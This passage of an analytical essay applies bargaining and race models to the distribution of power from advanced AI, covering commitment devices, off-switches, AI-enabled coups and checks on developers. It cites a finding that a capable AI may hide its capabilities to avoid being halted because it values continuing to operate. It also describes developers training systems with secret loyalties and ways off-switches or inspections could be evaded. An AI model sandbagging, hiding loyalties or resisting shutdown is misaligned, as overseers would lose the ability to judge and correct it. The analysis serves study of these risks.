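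Powell's 2006 article gives a general condition: a deal fails if power shifts by more in one period than the parties would save by not fighting. If the stakes stay the same, the parties are patient and fighting would destroy a fifth of everything, B fights when A's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. If fighting would destroy half of everything, no jump is large enough to make B fight. In the first case, a 40-point rise would lead to a fight if it came in one step, but could leave room for a deal if it came in two steps of 20.

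Powell describes two other ways for peace to break down. A state may find it cheaper to try to eliminate a threat than to pay for deterrence indefinitely. This might tempt a state that can barely afford to keep up in an AI race. Leaders may also choose a fight that is bad for their country if winning would help them stay in power.

### Who gains power from AI, and who loses it?

When one developer pulls ahead, its rivals and its own government may want to act while they still can. A rival might lobby for restrictions or try to steal the leader's work. The government might nationalise the company because it doubts it could still control the company in a few years. The company can promise to keep obeying the law, but that promise has the same weakness as A's promise of 5.5 units.

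A state that can nationalise gains power over investors once they have built a data center, because they can no longer take their money elsewhere. Suppose a project costs investors 40 and the state promises them 60. If they think there is more than a one in three chance that the state will seize the project without compensation, they will not build it. This commitment problem leads to lost investment, which is less visible than a fight. A government may also be gaining power over investors while losing it to the managers who run the AI systems, so it could be tempted to break its promises to investors while fearing that the managers will break theirs.

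The public may lose power without anyone deciding to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60 percent of US economic output has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. People influence the economy mainly by working and shopping, though they can also do so deliberately through strikes and boycotts. If AI does the work, strikes lose their force and most people have less to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has little incentive to keep representing its citizens.

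Kulveit and colleagues think this would be hard to stop because each loss makes the next more likely. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of their profits on influencing laws and public opinion. People might even grow richer, through welfare payments or shares, while losing their say over what the economy produces.

*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, compares this future to states that live on oil revenue and so have less reason to look after their people. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries are better evidence that a state can give people money without giving them much say in government.

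The two-period example assumes that B can act as a single party, and B fights as soon as it sees that its position will get worse. The public might not, because millions of people would have to agree on the danger and act together before their leverage declined.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses bargaining theory to work out when people could still expect a good deal. The other party in the model is AI itself or, if AI remains a tool, whoever controls it. Suppose people need 10 percent of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. A party that cared nothing for them would agree to leave them that much only as long as the loss of their cooperation, plus any damage they could do, would reduce its output by more than 10 percent. Even then, people might get less if the other party had more bargaining power. Mohseni assumes that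 AI will need people less as it improves, but acknowledges that new tasks for people might keep appearing.

Other writers doubt that everyone would lose power. A critic in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* thought it more plausible that AI would concentrate power among fewer people. The public would be weak either way, but the people who kept control could then still make binding promises to it if the right institutions existed. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and could redistribute money to those who lose their jobs. This assumes that votes will still count when the state no longer depends on the voters.

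### Can the parties bind themselves?

Mohseni recommends building commitment devices while people can still halt the transition to more capable and independent AI, because AI would have more bargaining power over the terms of any device built later. The same advice applies to a government losing control of a developer or a state falling behind a rival.

#### Property rights

Property law could give B a legal claim to 5.5 of the 11 units. The claim solves the commitment problem if a court can make A hand over the units after A has become much stronger. Courts can usually enforce such a claim against a company, but they have more difficulty with a government that controls the police. This is why open global investment relies on more than domestic law to deter seizure.

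In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud describes a future in which a small group of people legally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's. They produce nothing and don't make the decisions, so he thinks it is unclear whether anyone would respect their ownership in practice. He compares them to kings who once had absolute power and became figureheads. But he grants that their rights might survive, since keeping people alive would be very cheap in such an economy. Powerful owners could have another reason to respect small claims if they relied on the same laws to protect their property from one another.

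Mohseni argues that law only moves the problem to whoever enforces it. If the enforcer is an AI system, people depend on that system caring about them or having built-in limits it cannot remove.

#### Verifying computing power

Rivals could agree to limit the computing power they use for AI, and let inspectors count chips and check what the largest data centers are running. Chips are easier to monitor than ideas because they are physical objects. In the two-period example, a limit that kept A's chance of winning at 0.57 would preserve the deal even with 10 units at stake. B would get the 5.4 it could expect from fighting, and A would get 5.6, slightly more than it could expect from fighting now. Fearon likewise finds that a rising state can benefit from limiting its own strength if this prevents an attack.

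Inspecting A without limiting its growth in power could make matters worse. B fights in the example because it knows exactly how strong A will become, and better evidence would only make it more certain. Powell points out that Britain grew more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as Hitler's aims became clearer. Verification helps most if it reveals a violation early, while the other parties are still strong enough to respond.

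Computing power is also an imperfect measure of strength, since a developer that finds better methods can build a more capable system with the same chips. Testing the systems directly might reveal this, but Mohseni shows that a highly capable AI system may have a reason to hide its ability if people would halt it once they knew how capable it was. This applies even to a system that shares human goals, as long as it values continuing to operate. A developer that wanted to avoid a halt would have a similar motive. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

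Control over chips also mainly protects those who have it. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small group that controls something AI needs remains better off than it was before AI, until AI becomes almost independent of people. Everyone else comes to depend on AI's goodwill much earlier. A treaty between two governments that inspect each other's data centers could therefore keep the peace between them while doing little for the public in either country.

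#### Shared off-switches

An off-switch lets the weaker party punish a breach even after it can no longer win a fight. Suppose B could shut down 40 percent of the second period's 10 units if A broke the deal. A would then expect 5.3 from fighting instead of 8.9, so it could credibly promise B up to 4.7. Together with the first unit, B could get 5.7, which is more than the 5.4 it expects from fighting now. Mohseni notes that any fixed loss people can impose matters less as AI produces more. A switch that stops a fixed proportion of the systems would not have this weakness.

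The switch works only if A believes B would use it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI infrastructure may become like a power grid, which a society cannot shut off without immense harm. If B's own hospitals and banks ran on the same data centers, A might decide that B would not use the switch and ignore the threat. An automatic switch, which stops the systems unless B keeps renewing its permission, would make the threat more believable but could also cause a disaster by accident.

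A stronger party could get around the switch by secretly building data centers that lack it, so off-switches also depend on inspection. If several governments share the switch, the stronger party could win some of them over. For example, if shutting down a company requires two thirds of the governments to agree, the company is safe as long as slightly more than a third support it. B could also use the switch for extortion. If B can shut down A's systems at any time, it can demand more than the agreed share, and A then has to worry about whether B will keep its promises.

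#### Staged transfers

A could also pass some of its growing strength to B in stages. European states that took new territory once allowed their rivals compensating gains, which Fearon interprets as a way to reduce the incentive for preventive war. A leading developer might hand over chips or voting shares each time it pulled further ahead. Chips would protect B better than a promise of money, because they would improve B's position if the deal broke down.

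Transfers can also weaken the party that makes them. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared that Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. The two countries went to war, although Fearon thinks both clearly wanted to avoid it. A government that let one developer run its military systems in return for safety promises would similarly risk the developer using that position to demand more.

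Powell describes later work in which Fearon found that two states would never fight over concessions that affect their relative power if each small concession changed the balance only slightly. A large jump, such as the loss of a mountain pass, could still lead to war. Money, shares and chips can change hands in small amounts, but a trained AI model is more like the mountain pass, since anyone with a complete copy can use all of it.

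In Fearon's model, a party that keeps the peace through small concessions can lose a great deal without ever having a good reason to resist, because the other side always demands just enough to leave it indifferent between accepting and fighting. Kulveit and colleagues describe something similar happening to the public. *Position* recommends passing its tax early, before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. But a later government could repeal the tax, so passing it early doesn't guarantee the later payments.

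#### Votes

Voting rights may be more durable than payments because they let people decide on future payments themselves. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson use this idea to explain why nineteenth-century ruling elites gave the vote to poorer people who were likely to tax them. They argue that the elites feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises of money alone.

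In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years, perhaps because they are usually too disorganised. Suppose a revolution would leave them 5 units a year better off, and taxing the rich could give them up to 10. An elite that stays in power pays only when it feels threatened. If that happens one year in ten, its payments average about 1 unit a year, so the poor do better to revolt when they can. If the poor have the vote, they can set the tax themselves and collect 10 every year, so they have no reason to revolt.

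If revolution threatened in seven years out of ten, the payments would average 7 units, and the elite could keep its power. A strong and permanent threat can therefore make extending the vote less necessary. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party, introduced a welfare state without extending the vote, while Britain and France extended it.

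British history gives Acemoglu and Robinson some support. Riots preceded the reforms of 1832 and 1867, and Earl Grey, prime minister in 1832, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The 1867 reform increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product that year to about 19 percent by 1927. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* adds that revolutions in France and parts of Germany in 1848 preceded reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and competition within the elite probably also contributed, especially to votes for women.

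One objection is that governments lacked the administrative capacity to redistribute much through taxes before they extended the franchise. University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* cites research showing this, and notes that an elite may avoid building that capacity for fear of redistribution. The vote would then have secured less redistribution than it does in the model. Similarly, a vote on how to share AI profits would be worth little if the government could not find and tax them.

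The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away again. Yet France gave all men the vote in 1848, took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that excluding people becomes harder once they have votes and political parties. But *A Theory of Political Transitions* points out that the rich still have a reason to try, because poor voters tax them more heavily.

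If the public's leverage over AI is temporary, this theory suggests that it should ask for votes rather than a single payment. However, excluding voters hurt rulers partly because they needed those people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. AI could do much of that work, which would weaken strikes and might also leave the vote unprotected. Votes would be safer if they gave the public control over something the other parties could not easily replace, such as permission to run the data centers, and if the public won that control before its labour became dispensable.

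## Does dividing AI capability among rivals make a race safer or more dangerous?

When power can shift quickly, every developer wants to be the one that gains it. Dividing AI capability among several developers may stop any one from dominating the rest, but it also gives each someone to race against. In most mathematical models of AI races, adding racers increases the danger. But these models end when somebody wins, so they leave out what the winner might do with its power.

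### Teams, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the race model that Bova and colleagues later used to study the windfall clause. The team with the highest score (capability minus safety) wins, and its safety level, *s*, is the chance of avoiding a disaster. In the original version, each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* is enmity, how much a team minds a rival's success.

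Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. (This is less strange than it sounds, since a company may know its budget without knowing how hard advanced AI is to build.) All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But if it wins, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

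*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas to give the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1, meaning that a team gains as much by abandoning all safety work as by moving from the lowest capability to the highest.

| | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
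|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Teams know nothing** | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| **Teams know their own capability** | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| **Teams know every capability** | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity each increase the danger in every row. When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so close races are dangerous. The average lead is a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five.

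As an exception, having more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *μ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams skimp on safety in this case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

The race in this model is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak or that a rival is close has more reason to take risks. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing capabilities has opposing effects on risk, since states may discover that they are far apart or that they are close. It also finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance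 makes victory much more likely.

Sharing the prize would directly change only enmity. Suppose two teams agree that the winner will keep two thirds of the prize and the loser will get one third. Losing is then half as good as winning, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. If the teams know nothing about capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to zero. With five teams, the chance is still 60 percent at the same level of enmity. To reduce it to zero, the winner would have to keep only 24 percent of the prize and give each of the others 19 percent. The more teams in the race, the closer to equal their shares must be. A share of the profits may also do little to reduce enmity between states that fear military domination.

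### What makes racing labs go so fast?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three AI labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

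In the model, safety research accumulates, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches the most dangerous stages, but it also spends longer at each stage. Gan compares the race with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that is best for the labs as a group.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
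|---|---|---|---|
| **Three labs race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Labs count all the danger they add, but still compete for the prize** | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| **Labs get no prize for speed, but ignore part of the danger** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Common rule with at most a year's delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The three labs have two incentives to move faster than the common rule. First, a lab is more likely to win the commercial prize if it arrives early. Second, a catastrophe would destroy the value of all three labs, but each lab counts only its own loss, a third of the total.

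Gan measures these forces by how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 percentage points in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. Of this, 0.25 points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from ignoring the other labs' losses, and 7.5 from competition for the prize. Under a common rule, the labs require a reduction of only 0.25 points, because one of them will get the prize however slowly they all go.

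The contest's share of the gap in risk depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction that a common rule achieves. Removing the shared-hazard problem first lowers it to 33 percent, so removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The two shares average 65 percent. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if the prize for speed were three times as large.

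The 18 months and the 75 percent are scenario assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the reward for speed so that racing labs would spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other forces do not, so its large role is partly a result of the set-up. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 percent instead, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first, 20 percent when he removes it second, and 44 percent on average. A common rule still lowers the risk, from 25 to about 4 percent.

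The common rule would also nearly halt capability research. Labs and their investors would probably resist it, especially because they would forgo money they could earn along the way, which the model leaves out. The version with at most a year's delay is easier to imagine, but it leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

#### More labs, more safety work and more openness

The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs and 75 percent with three. It rises to 81 percent with four or five, because every lab then spends all it can on capability. These figures assume that the number of labs doesn't affect the total danger at a given speed. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

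One lab cannot reduce the risk much by slowing down alone. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and that drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

More safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe, but racing offsets some of the benefit. If all three labs raise the share of their computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, they also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. With the same share under a common rule, the chance would be 4.1 percent. For this reason, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

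Sharing the prize would slow the labs down. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is half of the labs' combined value at the end of the race. If the labs agreed to split half the prize equally and compete only for the rest, his figures imply that they would spend about 8 percent of their computing power on capability, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49 percent.

Full openness would do even more, because if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also move all the labs forward together, and Gan shows that they would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. Real openness would fall short, because labs publish late and keep some research private. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

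### Can rivals hold one another back?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms make the race riskier. Gan gives each new lab its own computing power, whereas this paper divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms. As the number of firms grows, the industry spends more of this pool on speed and less on safety.

Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches artificial general intelligence. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more computing power can make the race safer only below that critical number, when firms spend some of the extra power on safety. Limits on chips could therefore make the race more dangerous in a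 concentrated industry.

UChicago Harris also reports that rivals should slow down if one company can credibly commit to caution. Gan is less optimistic. In his main scenario, rivals slow down only partially. If the prize were small compared with the rest of a lab's value, they would speed up in response to slight restraint.

Models differ on whether a shared danger deters anyone from racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the danger has no effect on when developers act, because the risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a player compares moving first with letting a rival do so. A RAND model likewise suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, partly because one side's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to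 race too.

#### When danger leads to restraint

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how danger can lead two rivals to slow down. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. Otherwise, there is no risk. The leader can therefore reduce the danger by slowing down, as long as its rival does not overtake it.

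Firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does. Suppose that safety research moves at half a firm's top speed, and that each unit of capability raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 per unit of time than if both pace. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1 compared with racing too, because it loses its own extra growth and its rival's still lowers its profits. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, these two amounts determine whether the firms race or pace.

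| Rate of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

The middle row works like the coordination game. Either firm can enforce the pace by threatening to race if the other speeds up. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety research moved at three quarters of a firm's top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and firms facing a rate of 0.6 would no longer race.

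However, the firms must start early enough. If AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and living with too much risk in the meantime. The firms must also believe in the danger. The model assumes that both know how large it is, but real developers disagree widely, and one that thinks the rate is below 0.5 will race.

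Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm whose new capabilities become visible only after a delay can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. Openness makes a race safer in their model, but it usually makes a race more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Armstrong's teams choose their safety levels once, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speeding up and respond.

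#### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader might also persuade a rival to drop out by sharing technology. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a similar bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. Stafford and Trager find that when the winner stands to gain a great deal, the two states can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

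An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the winner of a race gets 100 units, the loser gets nothing, and each side loses 10 by racing. Under the pact, the leader is sure to win but gives the other state technology worth 20. That state accepts only if its chance of winning a race is at most 30 percent, because above that it would expect more than 20 from racing. The leader offers the pact only if that chance is at least 10 percent, because below that it would expect more from racing than the 80 it keeps under the pact. The pact therefore works only when the weaker state's chance is between 10 and 30 percent.

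Sharing technology has an advantage over paying a rival to stay out of the race. If the leader stops sharing, the rival still has the knowledge it received and can resume racing, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word. A dominant leader does not need such a pact, so other parties would need some other way to restrain it.

### People and language models in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants who played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the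 end won 100 units.

Unsafe play also put a winner's earnings at risk. The chance of losing them all was proportional to the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. For a winner that had played unsafe in every round, it was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. People played unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The rules of the game may help explain the first result. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, someone who played unsafe once against a rival who always played safe would win the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of losing it, even when the maximum risk was 90 percent.

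The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that when a player was level with a rival and had just played safe, the player's odds of playing unsafe were about 80 percent higher if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks. If both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter.

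The evidence for this second pattern is weak. The pattern was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis excluded each player's first choice. For players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way. The experiment also cannot show whether more rivals make a race more dangerous, because every race had two players. Players were not harmed by a rival's carelessness either, since only winners faced a setback, and only because of their own choices.

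In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same two-player race with seven language models. People played unsafe in 56 percent of the first five rounds. GPT-5-nano did so in 17 percent, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 in 33 percent, while three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Each model's choices were also less varied than people's.

The effect of falling behind differed between models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84 and 87 percent. When prompts described the company's executive as a risk-taker, GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often when leading than when last. The researchers suspect this is because unsafe play is how a company gets ahead, rather than because being ahead makes a model reckless.

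Adding players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these figures do not isolate the effect of more competition.

Instructions affected play much more than position in the race did. Changing the description of the executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies let AI agents manage parts of a real race, the instructions they give those agents could therefore matter more than how close the race is.

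It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

### What a single winner could do

In these models, the danger from racing is lowest when there are as few developers as possible. Gan's formulas imply that a single lab with no rivals would move at the pace of the common rule. But that lab, or whoever controlled it, might be able to take power from everyone else.

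Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone who seizes a state has always needed help from many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and they can refuse. AI systems that could do this work would let a small group manage without them. The three authors describe three ways in which this could happen:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader.
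- **Secret loyalty.** A developer could train its systems to serve a hidden master, and the loyalty might persist in later models and in systems that the armed forces buy.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people at a leading project could use its best systems for planning, hacking or weapons design before anyone else had anything comparable.

Buying systems from several developers would help with secret loyalties. Suppose each developer has a 5 percent chance of having hidden a loyalty in its systems, independently of the others. An army that buys everything from one developer has a 5 percent chance that its whole force answers to someone else. If it buys equally from three, there is a 14 percent chance that at least one developer has hidden a loyalty, but only a 0.7 percent chance that two or more have. Splitting purchases is therefore safer if a plotter needs most of the force, but more dangerous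 if a third of it is enough. The benefit also disappears if all three developers build on the same underlying model.

#### One project or several?

A single project, whether run by a government, a company or several countries together, would end the race among its members and let them pool their safety work. If it were far ahead of everyone else, it could also slow down without losing its lead. Thieves would have fewer places to steal from, but the one that remained would be a more valuable target.

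A national project would not end the race with other countries, and it might make that race more hostile. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, merging five teams with enmity of 0.5 into two national projects with enmity of 1 lowers the chance of disaster only from 60 to 50 percent if the teams know nothing about capabilities. If they know every capability, the chance stays at about 67 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between the United States and China would also make it much harder for them to cooperate on essential safety research.

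A national project would also give a head of government control of the most capable AI, and nonplus estimates that most of the risk of extreme concentration of power comes from heads of government. Davidson and his co-authors advise against centralising development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and say any such project should have safeguards against a coup from the start.

An international project could avoid some of these problems. If it were the only place where anyone could develop the most advanced AI, inspectors would not need to monitor many separate programmes in detail. But states would have to give up some sovereignty, and the people running the project would hold enormous power, so someone would still have to be able to stop them.

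### Balance among racers and checks on a leader

Having several developers about equally able to build the next system is different from having someone who can inspect a leader's work, refuse the leader something it needs, or stop it. The race models mostly suggest that evenly matched developers make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong's model, the leader is safest when it is far ahead, and with enmity of 0.5 it can take full safety precautions once its lead reaches half the range of capabilities. A large lead also makes a coup easier, so a leader with time to be careful needs outside checks more than one with close rivals does.

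People and institutions can check an AI developer without building advanced AI themselves. A chip supplier can withhold chips, a court can order a company to stop, and a project's internal rules can require several people to approve any military use. These checks do not create a rival for the leading developer to outrun, so they can restrain it without making it hurry.

Some checks would require access to advanced AI, though. A legislature or an auditor may be unable to detect a hidden loyalty, or defend itself against hacking, without systems about as capable as the leader's. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend that leading projects share their capabilities with several independent bodies. This does not add competitors to the race if those bodies can use the systems but not train their successors.

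The weakness is that the leader controls access to the model, so it could withdraw that access during a crisis, keep a better version for itself, or share a version that is secretly loyal to it. An auditor with its own copy of the model and its own data center would be much harder to cut off, but would also have most of what it needs to join the race.

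## Do developers, investors, governments and the public check one another in practice?

A court, customer, investor or voter with the power to restrain an AI developer may have no reason to use it.

### Setting interests against one another

James Madison made the classic case for mutual checks in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), an essay supporting the proposed US Constitution. He thought each branch of government needed both the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive to do so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who wants the Senate to stay important will oppose a president who tries to bypass it, even if the senator cares little about the constitution. The system therefore depends on conflicting interests among officials rather than on their virtue. If senators owed their seats to the president, they would rarely use the Senate's legal powers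 to resist the president, even though they still had them.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies similar reasoning to companies and governments in his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*. He argues that two natural limits used to stop them from growing too strong. Large organisations were slow and prone to internal disputes, and their knowledge leaked to rivals as workers changed jobs and competitors copied products. Automation weakens the first limit, because an organisation can grow without adding people who might disagree. Proprietary software weakens the second, because customers can use a product without being able to study or change it.

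Buterin's remedy is forced diffusion, meaning rules that make powerful organisations share more of what they know or control. His examples include the European Union's requirement for a common charging port and bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a rival. For AI, forced diffusion would reduce the reward for getting ahead, much like full openness in Gan's race model. It would also make dangerous capabilities more widely available, so Buterin wants defensive technologies to spread at the same time. A government strong enough to make every leading developer share its methods would itself need checking, especially if it kept a copy of those methods.

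*The Digital Gorilla* counts some AI systems as actors in their own right. An entity qualifies if others must plan around what it does, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass it. A fraud-detection system that freezes bank accounts would qualify, but a market would not because it is only the combined result of many separate decisions. Qualifying as an actor does not imply that a system is conscious or a legal person.

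This view draws attention to dependence on AI. Once an organisation has rebuilt its procedures around an AI system, removing the system becomes so disruptive that the legal right to do so is of little practical use. But counting AI as a fourth actor could make power look more divided than it is, because a model that a company trains and can retrain is not an independent check on that company.

### When does it pay to enforce the rules?

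Madison's point about motives applies to regulators too, and evolutionary game theory can be used to study it. In these models, strategies spread because members of a population copy whichever one has the highest payoff. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models three populations. Users decide whether to use AI systems, developers decide whether to follow safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them.

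Suppose, with invented numbers, that following the rules costs a developer 2 and that a strict regulator fines violators 3. Developers then follow the rules if they expect enforcement more than two thirds of the time. Enforcement costs the regulator 1, so if lenient regulators receive the same budget as strict ones, more regulators become lenient and more developers build unsafe systems. Users harmed by those systems then stop using them.

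*Trust AI Regulation?* finds two ways to encourage regulators to enforce the rules. Governments can reward regulators that do their job well, which produces some safe development as long as unsafe systems are not too harmful to users. Users can also base their trust on the regulator's record. Suppose a regulator gains 4 when people use the systems it oversees, and people use them only if it has a record of enforcement. A lenient regulator then saves 1 but loses 4, so enforcement spreads.

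The second remedy may be fragile. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models played the three roles in a similar game. The models trusted less and broke the rules more often than the theory predicts. Cooperation could also get worse when users' trust depended on the regulator's reputation.

*Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who deal with the same developer repeatedly and choose how often to check its systems. Regulators only set the punishment. Strong punishment makes safe development worthwhile in the long run, while weak punishment lets unsafe strategies persist or even dominate.

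Checking is also hard to keep up. If a developer gains 1 by cutting a corner and loses 10 when a user notices, users can deter it by checking slightly more than one time in ten. But once every developer behaves well, checking seems like a waste of time, and as users stop, developers start to benefit from cutting corners again.

Real users can rarely see how strict a regulator or auditor is, and many of the people an unsafe system could harm never chose to use it. The models also leave out investors, and the regulators in the models neither buy AI nor own shares in AI companies.

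### Checks inside companies

Real cases are harder to interpret than theoretical models, partly because the visible ones are a skewed sample. Disputes reach the news when someone resists. If an executive drops a plan because the board would reject it, the check has worked, but nobody outside hears about it.

#### OpenAI's board

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company. Investors had no vote on who sat on the board. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

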